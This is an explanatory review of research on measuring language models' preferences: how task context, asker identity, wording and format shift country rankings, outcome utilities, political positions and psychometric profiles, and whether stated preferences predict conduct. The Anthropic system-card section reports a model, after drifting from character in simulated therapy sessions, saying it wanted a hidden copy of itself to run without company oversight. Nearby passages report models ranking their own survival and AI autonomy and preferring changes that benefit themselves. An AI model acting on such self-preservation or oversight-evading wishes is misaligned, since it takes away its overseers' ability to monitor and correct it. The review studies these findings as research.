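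GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to a repeated query 97% of the time, though a different prompt might have produced different answers. About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. When the researchers asked ChatGPT through its ordinary interface for the best country in the world, it listed several criteria and several countries. They acknowledge that forcing a choice suppresses nuance that real users would see, and they suggest testing open-ended questions.

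### The same choices in five writing tasks

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated a smaller version of this audit within different writing tasks. Four versions of the prompt opened with a line naming the task, which was a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The question and the two countries came next, followed by an instruction to do the task and state which country the model preferred. A fifth, "neutral" version asked only the question. The models could write up to 768 tokens (words or word fragments) before committing to an answer, and a general instruction told them never to refuse or call the countries equal.

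The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on six questions comparing 15 countries. Four were matters of taste (which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture), and two were largely matters of fact (which is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy). With 20 repeats in each order, each model made 126,000 choices.

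For each model and question, they compared the contexts two at a time, which made 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37% of them. The researchers also measured the effect of smaller changes to the prompt, using only Llama-3.3-70B:

- Changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%).
- Paraphrasing the lines that set the context did so in 3 of 30 (10%).
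- Changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%).

About 5% of comparisons would pass by chance at the significance level used, so this test showed no sign that temperature mattered. For paraphrasing, three passes out of 30 could also be chance, although a second test, based on each country's rank, showed some effect.

The 37% is the share of comparisons in which the test detected any difference, however small, not the share of choices that changed. The test can also miss changes, because it pools 105 pairs of countries and shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. In Llama-3.3-70B's rankings on matters of taste, the average country moved about one place out of 15 between contexts, and the largest move was six places. Paraphrasing moved the average country about a third of a place, though that figure also includes the factual questions, on which rankings moved less.

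Seven of the countries belong to the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and eight to the Global South. The table shows how many places higher, on average, Llama-3.3-70B ranked the Northern countries on matters of taste. The largest possible lead is 7.5 places, which would mean every Northern country ranked above every Southern one.

| Context | Northern lead, original wording | Northern lead, paraphrased |
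|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The vlog accounts for most of the variation. Llama-3.3-70B favoured the North in all five contexts, but by four times as much on the bare question as in the vlog. Compared with its own average, each of the five models leaned further North on the bare question and further South in the vlog. An audit that uses only bare questions will therefore tend to find more Northern bias than one that also covers other tasks.

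Trhlik and colleagues found that Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the South on matters of taste. This is evidence against a Northern bias in generative AI in general. It does not contradict the rankings that Kerche and colleagues found for GPT-4o mini, because Trhlik and colleagues did not test that model.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons, and Llama-3.1-8B was the least, with 15. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity grows with capability, which may be right, since a more capable model can take more account of what a task requires. But Claude also gave contradictory answers less often when the order of the countries changed, except in Reddit posts, and more consistent answers make small shifts easier to detect. The researchers make the same point about a rerun in which Llama-3.3-70B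 had to answer without writing anything first. The number of significant comparisons rose from 22 to 41, even though the Northern lead fell by only about one place between the bare question and the vlog, compared with about two in the original run.

### Changes in the ranking of outcomes

Trhlik and colleagues then took 50 outcomes based on *Utility Engineering* and asked each model about all 1,225 pairs in all five contexts. They fitted a separate utility model to the answers from each context. The two experiments together produced more than 1.2 million choices.

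The broad ranking of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.96. Nuclear war stayed near the bottom whether the model was answering a bare question or writing a school essay. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

These results are compatible, because a correlation of 0.96 across 50 outcomes still allows typical shifts of about four places. Each outcome also had ten chances to count towards the 60.8%, one for each pair of contexts. In a single comparison between two contexts, 21.9% of outcomes changed significantly, and the average shift was 2.5 places. The table breaks this down by subject, averaged over the five models.

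| Subject | Number of outcomes | Average shift in rank | Significant changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 9 | 3.1 | 34% |
| Human life | 14 | 2.9 | 24% |
| The model's own survival and values | 4 | 2.7 | 22% |
| Power and autonomy of AI systems | 6 | 2.7 | 19% |
| Money | 11 | 2.1 | 20% |
| World events | 6 | 1.4 | 7% |

The researchers conclude that preferences are least stable where there is least objective basis for an answer, but the spacing of the outcomes may explain much of this pattern. The human-life outcomes consist of one death averted or one healthy year of life added in each of seven world regions. A model that values lives almost equally will place these close together, so their order can easily change. The world events are further apart, ranging from a cure for Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war.

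Trhlik and colleagues also describe self-preservation as one of the least stable subjects, which matters because some of the most alarming claims about AI preferences involve it. But in three of the five models, the four self-preservation outcomes kept the same order among themselves and moved only relative to other outcomes. Mistral Small 4 was the main exception.

Some of the shifts would still matter to someone assessing safety. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death there when it wrote school essays. It did so for two regions in vlogs and for none in the other three contexts. A researcher who tested only one context could have reported either ordering as Claude's view, depending on which context they chose.

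### How far the exchange rates moved

The study's most striking number is a 2.47-fold shift in exchange rates between contexts. In their abstract, Trhlik and colleagues describe an exchange rate as the number of lives in one region that equal one life in another, but their experiment did not measure that. Every human-life outcome involved a single death or a single year of life, so they could not fit a logarithmic curve like the one in *Utility Engineering*. Instead, they set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's, ignoring minus signs. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the largest of the five contexts' ratios by the smallest. The median result ranged from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 2.47 is the average of the five models' medians.

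A change in context can shift the ratio of two utilities less than it shifts the exchange rate between the quantities being valued. Suppose saving one life has a utility of 2.0 in region A and 1.6 in region B, and in another context the utility for B falls to 1.0. The ratio rises from 1.25 to 2, a 1.6-fold increase. If utility increases with the natural logarithm of the number of lives saved, with a slope of 0.5, the number of lives in B valued equally to one life in A rises from about 2.2 to 7.4, a 3.3-fold increase.

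The ratio can also exaggerate a change when the denominator is close to zero. If a small benefit has a utility of 0.10 in one context and 0.02 in another, while a larger benefit stays at 1.0, the ratio rises from 10 to 50. With standard deviations of 0.6, the model would still choose the larger benefit about as often, 86% of the time in the first context and 88% in the second. Small denominators probably explain the most extreme results, such as the 5% of pairs in Mistral Small 4 whose ratios shifted more than 155-fold.

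The zero point, which is the utility of "no change", can also move. Two outcomes with utilities of 2 and 1 have a ratio of 2. If "no change" becomes less attractive by one unit, their utilities become 3 and 2 and the ratio falls to 1.5, although the model still chooses between the two outcomes as before. Something like this may have happened with Mistral Small 4, which strongly disfavoured the status quo in Reddit posts.

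It is also unclear how much of the 2.47 comes from context. The largest and smallest of five estimates will differ somewhat even if context has no effect, and the researchers tested the effects of paraphrasing and temperature only on the country rankings.

Dividing by the utility of receiving a million dollars, or 100 million, is safer if those utilities are well away from zero. The median shift for the human-life outcomes was 1.84-fold with the first divisor and 1.93-fold with the second, so some of the instability is probably real. It may be smaller under the original protocol, in which models answered immediately. When Qwen3-30B had to answer without writing first, its median shift between pairs of outcomes fell from 2.33 to 1.36.

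### The model's preference or a guess about the audience

A model writing a vlog may be choosing whatever suits the speaker and the viewers, just as a speechwriter can praise Kenya in a speech for the Kenyan ambassador and Peru in one for the Peruvian ambassador without changing her mind about either country. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its guess about what the user expects. They argue that the choices depend on context either way. This is true and is enough for predicting what a model will write, but it does not show whether the model's own preferences changed.

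The researchers varied the task partly because, unlike assigning a character, this does not tell the model to act as someone else. The vlog may be an exception, since the model has to write in the first person for the user who will deliver the script. The question may also change meaning. Several outcomes begin with "you", such as receiving a million dollars or stopping an attempt to shut "you" down, and in a script for a human presenter, "you" could mean the presenter.

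Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked a crash in the American housing market higher in the Reddit posts than it did elsewhere. This looks very much like a guess about what Reddit users would like. A post welcoming falling house prices could plausibly be popular on Reddit, and a model that has learned from such posts could write one without wanting a crash.

Catering to an audience does not fully explain the effect of context. Context also made a significant difference in 31% of the comparisons on factual questions, such as life expectancy, where the correct answer does not depend on the reader. The tasks also changed how the models reasoned. In news articles, they first named a winner a little over halfway through the text on average, while in vlogs and answers to the question alone, they usually waited until the final third. A model that names a winner early may spend the rest of the text defending its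 choice, whereas one that waits has more considerations to draw on.

Researchers could test whether the model is guessing at readers' tastes by stating in the prompt that the readers have no preference between the countries. They could also move the choice outside the text, for example by having the model write the article or vlog and then decide which country should receive a donation. If the choice still depended on which format the model had written, a guess about readers' tastes would be a less likely explanation.

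### Why a bare question is also a context

A bare question also influences how a model answers, so we can't assume that the answer to it is the model's real view and that the other answers are distortions. A model has to infer from any prompt what kind of reply is appropriate, and a bare question with two options suggests a formal comparison. In the country experiment, the models' answers to the bare question contained more hedging words than their answers in any other context. The vocabulary of the bare-question answers was also close to that of the news articles.

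The bare question produced the strongest lean towards the North relative to each model's average, and in the utility experiment only the Reddit context produced rankings that differed more from the rest. Trhlik and colleagues therefore describe the bare question as one framing among several. That framing is the right one for predicting how a model answers people who ask bare questions, but a newspaper that uses a model to draft articles would learn more from the news context.

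The same caution applies to the other four contexts, which are all short writing tasks in English. They do not show how a model's choices would change if it were reviewing a legal contract or managing a hospital's appointments.

### How the asker changes the answer

Anthropic has found similar effects when it varies who is asking. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on its tests of the new model, Anthropic describes asking models to choose between two situations. In one, the company made a change for the model's benefit that the model had suggested in earlier interviews. In the other, the model gave a user minor help, such as saving them several hours of work.

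The researchers asked this as a plain question, then with an opening line saying they worked on Anthropic's model welfare team. Another version included a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The table shows how often each model chose the change that benefited it.

| Model | Plain question | Welfare team | Note about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
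| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

(The card is inconsistent about which of the last two figures for Mythos Preview belongs to which version. The order here follows the pattern in the other models.)

Anthropic also asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, and Mythos Preview disagreed with its majority answer only 8% of the time. Its answers were therefore stable under rewording, but one sentence about the asker changed them considerably. Similarly, Llama-3.3-70B's country rankings changed more between tasks than between paraphrases. The models ranked in the same order in all versions of the question, so the results support the claim that Mythos Preview chooses these changes more often than Sonnet 4.6 does, but they do not support any single percentage as the strength of its preference.

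The added sentences could have affected the answers in more than one way. A message from the welfare team might suggest that the change is really on offer, which is a sensible reason to take the option more seriously. It might also hint at the answer the team hopes to hear. The note about training is both a hint and an argument, and a person convinced by it could reasonably change their answer.

In another test, Anthropic measured preferences by having models choose one task from each pair and, in the standard version, carry it out. It ranked 3,600 tasks and repeated the test with different instructions. In one version, it told the model that other agents would do the tasks it didn't choose, and in others it asked which task seemed most enjoyable or engaging. For Mythos Preview, the rankings had correlations of 0.73 to 0.89. The correlation between the tasks it preferred and those it considered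 most helpful was only 0.48, but this is not evidence that its preferences are unstable, because a person can also prefer one task while thinking another would help more.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports on interviews in which another model asked Mythos 5 about its circumstances. Mythos 5 rated how positively it felt on a seven-point scale. Its average rating differed by 0.85 between interviewers who led it positively and those who led it negatively. Its overall average of 4.51 was only 0.13 above that of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference that small between models means little unless the interviewers behave the same way.

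The choice also depended on who would benefit. Mythos 5 chose a change for its own benefit over being more helpful to a user 19% of the time, compared with 27% when the change would benefit another running copy of Claude instead. Caring more about another than about oneself is a consistent preference, but a study that tested only one version of the choice could not have found it.

Conversation history had a more worrying effect. Anthropic selected three simulated therapy sessions in which Mythos 5 had drifted from its usual character and added the interview questions at the end. The model rated its circumstances more negatively than it had in the ordinary interviews. In one session, it had said it wanted a hidden copy of itself to run without the company's oversight. In its welfare assessment, Anthropic assumes that the preferences it measures roughly match those of the copies people use.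 It considers this likely for most copies because such drift was rare in its tests, but acknowledges that it has not quantified how far the assumption holds.

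## From a few questions to a model's whole outlook

Calling a model "left-leaning" or "Western" implies how it would answer questions it wasn't asked. Someone who reads that a model is left-leaning because it supported gun control and abortion rights will expect it to favour higher taxes on the rich. That expectation is reasonable only if models that give liberal answers on the first two issues tend to give one on the third. Philip Converse called this kind of link between attitudes "constraint" and found little of it in most of the American public.

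Parties, churches and friends help explain why some of people's opinions go together. Models don't belong to parties, so opinions that go together among voters may not go together in models. Researchers have to check this using the models' own answers.

### Exceptions that an overall label hides

Khan and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models with American survey respondents. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, gave typically liberal answers but notably conservative ones on religion. Extrapolating from their answers on other subjects would have given the wrong picture of their answers on religion. Calling a model "Western" can mislead in a similar way. Khan and colleagues also cite work by Tao and colleagues, in which GPT models consistently favoured self-expression but varied considerably on whether they favoured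 secular or traditional values.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, looked for such exceptions in 43 models. They took 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 Americans, told each model to pretend to be a US voter, and asked for a one-word answer such as "support" or "oppose". Every model they placed on a single scale computed from all the answers fell on the Democratic side.

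Positions on individual issues were more mixed. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The label therefore fits most issues but can be badly wrong about one. Some of the exceptions may be flukes, though, because the 46 questions cover eight issue areas, an average of fewer than six per area.

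The researchers also measured how consistent each model was. They scored every conservative answer as +1 and every liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of the 46 scores. A higher variance means a more even mix of conservative and liberal answers. The models averaged 0.60, strong partisans 0.61 and the median voter 0.79. By this measure the models resemble strong partisans, although the researchers liken the models' mix of positions to that of moderate voters in the paper's abstract.

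When every score is +1 or −1, however, the variance is always one minus the square of the average. A respondent with 82% liberal answers and one with 82% conservative answers both have a variance of about 0.59, whichever questions make up the other 18%. The variance therefore shows only how heavily the answers lean to one side. It can't distinguish a model with a few stray answers on every issue from one that is liberal on everything except policing, though a user could learn to expect only the second model's exceptions.

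The same problem affects a finding about training. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models with their base versions, which had not yet been trained as assistants. The base versions gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the trained versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. The researchers suggest that assistant training makes a model's positions more coherent. But it also moved all three models to the left, and this measure does not distinguish a stronger lean from greater coherence.

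A better test of extrapolation is whether models keep the same political ranking when the questions change. The models also voted on 1,221 bills in the role of members of Congress. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the bills but among the most liberal on the survey, and Phi 3.5 MoE was the reverse. The models' roles differed between the two tests as well, so the change of issues may not be the only cause. Still, anyone predicting these two models' order on the survey from their votes would have got it wrong.

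### Cultural profiles with some dimensions missing

Khan and colleagues tested extrapolation more formally, using the six Hofstede dimensions from their cover-letter experiment. A standard 24-question survey gives a score on each dimension, and 65 countries have complete results from human respondents. The researchers divided the countries at random among five models, 13 to each, and prompted each model to answer from the perspective of its countries.

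They then grouped the countries with similar scores into clusters, first using all six dimensions and then every smaller set. If a few dimensions are enough to characterise a culture, clusters based on two should look much like clusters based on six.

To compare the groupings, the researchers used the adjusted Rand index. It counts the pairs of countries that share a cluster in both groupings, then corrects for the number that would do so by chance:

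ARI = (matched pairs − expected pairs) / (maximum pairs − expected pairs)

Suppose six countries form the clusters ABC and DEF when the researcher uses all six dimensions, but AB and CDEF when the researcher uses only two. Of the 15 possible pairs of countries, 6 share a cluster in the first grouping, 7 in the second, and 4 in both. Chance alone would produce 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 matches. The formula uses the average of 6 and 7, which is 6.5, as the maximum. The index is therefore (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

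The index was close to chance with few dimensions and rose above 0.8 as the researchers included more. Both results held for the human data as well as the models, so people's answers to a few cultural questions are also a poor guide to the rest. This is not very surprising, since Hofstede meant the dimensions to capture different aspects of a culture.

The rise to 0.8 is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it looks, because the smaller sets of dimensions overlap with the full set of six. Even if all six were unrelated and equally spread out, any five would account for five sixths of the squared distance between countries on average, and the index would reach 1 once the sixth was added. A test without this overlap would compare clusters based on three dimensions with clusters based on the other three, and there are ten ways to make that split. An index well above zero would then show that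 some dimensions predict others.

Each model also answered for different countries, so two countries could end up in the same cluster because the same model answered for both. And the experiment concerns how models portray 65 countries, which is a different question from whether a model's own answers on one issue predict its answers on another.

### Whether answers go together as they do in people

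A model can match a population's average answer to every question and still combine the answers in an unusual way. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested for this by calculating the correlation between answers to every pair of 143 World Values Survey questions, across human respondents in each country and across repeated runs of each model. For example, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home.

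One version of Mistral 7B, which reasoned before answering, came very close to Americans' average answers. The mean squared difference was 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as between some pairs of Western countries. But the correlations between its answers were much further from the American ones, at a distance of 1.62, whereas distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Its answers were also more strongly correlated than people's, with an overall correlation strength of 2.80 compared with about 1.66. Llama 3 8B matched the averages less well, but its correlation strength of 1.70 was close to the human figure.

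Part of the excess may come from the procedure. Each run put all the questions in one conversation, so a model's earlier answers could make its later ones more consistent with them. Correlations from a few dozen runs are also noisier than those from thousands of people, which makes the distances larger. The four models had only seven to nine billion parameters, but *Probable but Not Valid (2026)*, an audit of models that simulate survey respondents, found a similar pattern in a wider range of models. The median correlation between questions was 0.36 for the models and 0.22 for 263 people.

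These correlations concern different runs of one model. To predict an untested answer from a model's profile, a researcher needs to know whether *models* that differ on one subject also differ on another. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires on subjects such as personality, values and well-being, presenting each item in a separate request so that the models couldn't read their earlier answers.

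The researchers calculated one score per questionnaire and looked for the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. This component explained 47.1% of the variation, compared with the roughly 8% expected if the 45 scores had been unrelated. Scores on 32 of the questionnaires correlated with the component at above 0.5 or below −0.5, so knowing a model's score on one questionnaire often helps considerably in predicting its score on another.

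This supports extrapolation, but not the questionnaires' labels for what they measure. The component seems to reflect two habits of answering that affect many questionnaires. One is a willingness to claim inner experiences, such as imagery or bodily sensations. A model that scores low on an empathy questionnaire may just be unwilling to say that it feels anything. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less about many items on inner experience. A score that gave more weight to items on which disagreement fell correlated with the component at 0.864. The other habit is a tendency to give socially desirable answers.

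The evidence for this reading is incomplete. Human raters judged 289 items on six properties, including inner experience and social desirability, but these properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component. Scores on the component also differed widely between models from the same developer. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54, so a profile of one would have been a poor guide to the other.

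A model's answers within one questionnaire can also be consistent simply because it recognises what the items measure. According to *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior (2025)*, the wording of items in established questionnaires reveals this to models. A model that recognises ten items as being about honesty may answer all ten the same way, but that pattern may not extend to situations where nobody mentions honesty.

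Other evidence is more favourable. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models (2025)* inferred each model's values from its responses to two very different sets of prompts, one made for psychological measurement and one designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. Each model's two profiles had a correlation of 0.87 on average. But each profile had only five dimensions, including social responsibility and risk-taking, so a very low risk-taking score in both could produce much of this correlation. The result therefore supports claims about a model's broadest priorities more than claims about its views on particular issues.

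### Short and long answers

A profile drawn from short answers may also not hold for the longer answers that people usually read. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers from five families of small open models, using 1,360 everyday dilemmas. One dilemma asked whether a woman should disclose her health status publicly. The dataset, which covers 301 values, links disclosure to values such as honesty and courage, and silence to values such as privacy and independence.

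For short answers, the models chose an action, and the researchers updated an estimate for each value involved using TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates video-game players from the results of team matches. If a model keeps choosing actions that favour honesty, whatever other values those actions favour, honesty gets a high rating. For long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values they preferred. GPT-4o then labelled the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier scored higher.

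The short and long profiles were only weakly correlated. Training the models as assistants modestly improved the agreement. Long answers did not always agree with one another either. The profiles from 10 and 20 arguments were more similar to each other than to the profile from 5. Long answers to the dilemmas were more consistent than long answers to survey questions about public issues such as crime and automation.

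A weak correlation between two noisy measures can hide a strong one between the things they measure. The standard correction is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

Reliability is the correlation between a measure and a fresh repeat of itself. If the short profile had a reliability of 0.6 and the long one 0.5, even perfect underlying agreement would give an observed correlation of only 0.55. This much noise is plausible with 301 values, many of which appear in few dilemmas. Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers to the same prompts and compared the resulting profiles, which gives an idea of how noisy the long format is. OLMo 7B was inconsistent even across these repeated long answers, so its weak agreement between formats is hard to interpret.

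The two profiles also measure different things. Choosing to disclose Emma's condition counts in favour of every value linked to disclosure, including any that played no part in the choice. The order of arguments may reflect which one is easiest to explain, despite the instruction. A researcher could isolate the effect of length by asking for a decision in both formats and comparing the decisions. The study is still a good reason not to assume that a ranking of values from short answers describes how the same model will argue at length.

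### Wordings and issues as samples

All of these extrapolations raise a statistical problem that researchers in other fields have studied for decades. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates the problem with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. In one, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, the region responds more to nouns than to verbs. Both titles could describe the same data, but the second also covers thousands of words that nobody tested.

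Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, argues that psychologists make broad claims using statistics suited to narrower ones. They treat the people in a study as a random sample from a larger population, so the error bars account for how other people might respond differently. But they treat the words, tasks or research sites as if no others existed, while drawing conclusions that cover all of them. The error bars are then too narrow for the conclusion, and false positives become much more common.

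Experiments on language models often use repeated runs of a prompt in place of human participants. The error bars then show how much the answer would vary if the researcher repeated the same prompt, but not how much it would vary with other wordings or on other issues.

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, corrects for this by dividing the variation in a set of scores into parts called variance components. In a simple case with one yes-or-no question, suppose half of all reasonable wordings make a model answer yes 70% of the time, and the other half make it answer yes 30% of the time. The average over wordings is 50%. Each wording's rate is 0.2 away from that average, so the variance between wordings is 0.2², or 0.04. The variance within a wording is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If a researcher draws V wordings at random and asks each one R times, the standard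 error of the average is:

SE = √(0.04 / V + 0.21 / (V × R))

With one wording and 1,000 repeats, the standard error is √(0.04 + 0.00021), or about 0.20. With 20 wordings and 50 repeats of each, it is √(0.002 + 0.00021), or about 0.047. Both designs use 1,000 calls to the model, but the second is more than four times as precise.

The first researcher would not notice the problem, because the usual formula for repeated answers leaves out the first term and gives a standard error of about 0.014. If the wording was one of the favourable ones, the researcher would report that the model answers yes 70% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 73%. The average over wordings is 50%, far outside that interval, and more repeats would only narrow the interval around 70%.

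A researcher also can't estimate the variance between wordings from just one wording. With 20 wordings, they can calculate the variance of the 20 averages and subtract the part due to sampling. If the averages had a variance of 0.0442, sampling would account for 0.21 / 50 = 0.0042 of it, leaving 0.04. With only a few wordings, this estimate is very rough. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives an example with simulated ratings, where four prompts produced an estimate of 0.053 with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

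A claim about a model's outlook covers many issues, so it needs another term. Suppose a researcher wants the average share of liberal answers over all political issues, and this share varies between issues with a variance of 0.05. If each of N issues has its own V wordings, the standard error becomes:

SE = √(0.05 / N + 0.04 / (N × V) + 0.16 / (N × V × R))

The last component is smaller than before because the components of a yes-or-no answer's variance can't add up to more than 0.25. The table shows four ways to use 1,000 calls.

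| Issues | Wordings per issue | Repeats per wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 0.228 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 0.103 |
| 50 | 4 | 5 | 0.037 |
| 50 | 20 | 1 | 0.035 |

An estimate based on a single issue is almost useless as a description of the model's politics, even if the researcher tests 20 wordings. If the study covers 50 issues, it hardly matters how the researcher divides the remaining calls between wordings and repeats.

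This assumes that each issue has separately written questions. If they all use one template, such as "Do you agree or disagree?", any tendency to agree affects every answer, and adding issues won't average it out. *Ask Which, Not How Good (2026)* makes the same point about benchmarks judged by a language model, where more questions cannot remove an error that comes from the choice of judge. Similarly, more dilemmas would not have corrected any systematic mistakes GPT-4o made when labelling values for Nair and Wang.

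Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies a fuller version of this formula to real evaluations, with terms for judges, temperature and interactions. In tasks about safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. In a simulation based on chatbot comparisons, 95% confidence intervals contained the right value only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons. As in the example above, the larger sample narrowed the interval without moving it closer to the average over all prompts and judges.

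The wording component can also be very small. In Messing's safety task, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judges accounted for 43.8%. The value of 0.04 used above would be far too high for a task like that. Preference questions may well be more sensitive to wording, since wording and format changed the answers so much in earlier experiments, but a researcher has to estimate the component for the specific questions in their study.

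### Choosing the population

The calculation depends on a defined population of prompts, which statistics can't supply. Messing's reanalysis of the MMLU exam shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. Across four versions of the instructions, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until they were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth version because it changed the answer format, which is sensible for measuring knowledge, but a study of how the model performs with careless users might need to include it.

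Kishore describes two errors in choosing paraphrases. One is to include a paraphrase that adds a new criterion, which exaggerates the variance because it is a different question. The other is to use only nearly identical paraphrases, which hides the variance because the differences that matter are never tested. Kishore recommends asking two experts to confirm that the wordings are equivalent before collecting any data. This helps with the first error more than the second, since near-copies are certain to pass.

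Sometimes the questions tested are the whole population of interest. A newspaper that wants to know how a model answers the 30 questions in its own election quiz needs no term for issues in its statistical model, because it isn't generalising to other questions. *NIST's New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction for exams between benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions and needs wider error bars. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

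The same choice arises for models. A claim about GPT-4o needs no term for variation between models, but a claim about the outlook of "AIs" treats the tested models as a sample. In Kishore's simulation, ratings from three models had a reliability of 0.98 for claims about those three and 0.93 for claims about models in general. Real models are also less independent than a random sample, because developers train them on overlapping text.

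A researcher who has chosen a population must still decide how to weight its members. In the example with two kinds of wording, the average was 50% because both kinds were equally common. If users chose the favourable kind nine times out of ten, 66% of the model's answers to them would be yes. Both averages are correct, but only the second predicts how often those users will get a yes.

Issues need the same care, since researchers pick them by hand instead of drawing them at random, and often pick the most contested ones. A standard error doesn't account for subjects missing from the list. Fifty issues with 20 wordings each would have given a precise estimate of how liberal text-davinci-003 was, but if none of the fifty had concerned religion, the estimate would have missed the model's conservative answers on that subject.

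## Whether stated preferences predict what a model does

Even a precise estimate of how a model answers questions may not predict what it does when it advises people, spends money or runs software. To test whether it does, researchers need to measure both the model's stated preferences and its behaviour, and they should do so in separate conversations.

Suppose a model says it prefers one charity to another, and the user then asks where to donate. The model can read its earlier answer, so it may recommend the same charity just to stay consistent. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) warns that models often do this when a general question and a concrete one share a chat session. If the researcher starts a new conversation for each question, the first answer can't influence the second.

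### Donation advice, refusals and test scores

Katarina Slama and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute used this design in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. They tested five unnamed leading models on 72 entities that could receive donations. Each model chose between the entities in all 2,556 possible pairs, five times per pair and with the order counterbalanced. The researchers ranked the entities from these choices using Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the entities in a single reply. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 in all five models.

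The researchers then measured several kinds of conduct in separate queries.

| Conduct | Link with stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advising a user how to divide 100,000 dollars among 36 entities | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
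| Answering reading-comprehension questions | Higher accuracy for preferred entities in two models, lower in one, no significant link in two |
| Completing tasks as an agent | No significant difference in any model |

In the reading test, the user was in a competition and would donate the winnings to a named entity if the model answered correctly. In two models, accuracy rose with preference for the entity (correlations of 0.55 and 0.64). These correlations measure how consistently accuracy rose, not how much. In the model with the higher correlation, accuracy was 88.9% for the least-preferred entities and 89.5% for the most-preferred, a difference too small for users to notice.

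The agentic tasks came from GAIA, a set of problems for AI assistants, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Slama and colleagues compared each model's five favourite entities with its five least favourite, with 1,325 attempts per group on GAIA and 400 on Cybench. If half the attempts succeeded, the margin of error on the difference in success rates would be about 4 percentage points for GAIA and 7 for Cybench. The experiment could have detected a model that badly neglected work for entities it disliked, but not an effect as small as the one on the reading test. They also caution that these tests had little statistical power.

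Preferences probably predicted advice so well because asking which entity a model prefers is very close to asking which one a user should support. Both questions require the model to compare the merits of the same two entities. Anything that makes a model favour an entity, such as praise for it in the training text, would affect both answers. The advice matched the pairwise preferences slightly better than the models' own direct rankings did, though the direct rankings covered only half the entities. In the reading test, by contrast, the entity has no bearing on which answer is correct, and developers train models heavily to answer correctly. The advice result therefore shows only that stated preferences predict a closely related behaviour, but it still matters because people ask models where to donate.

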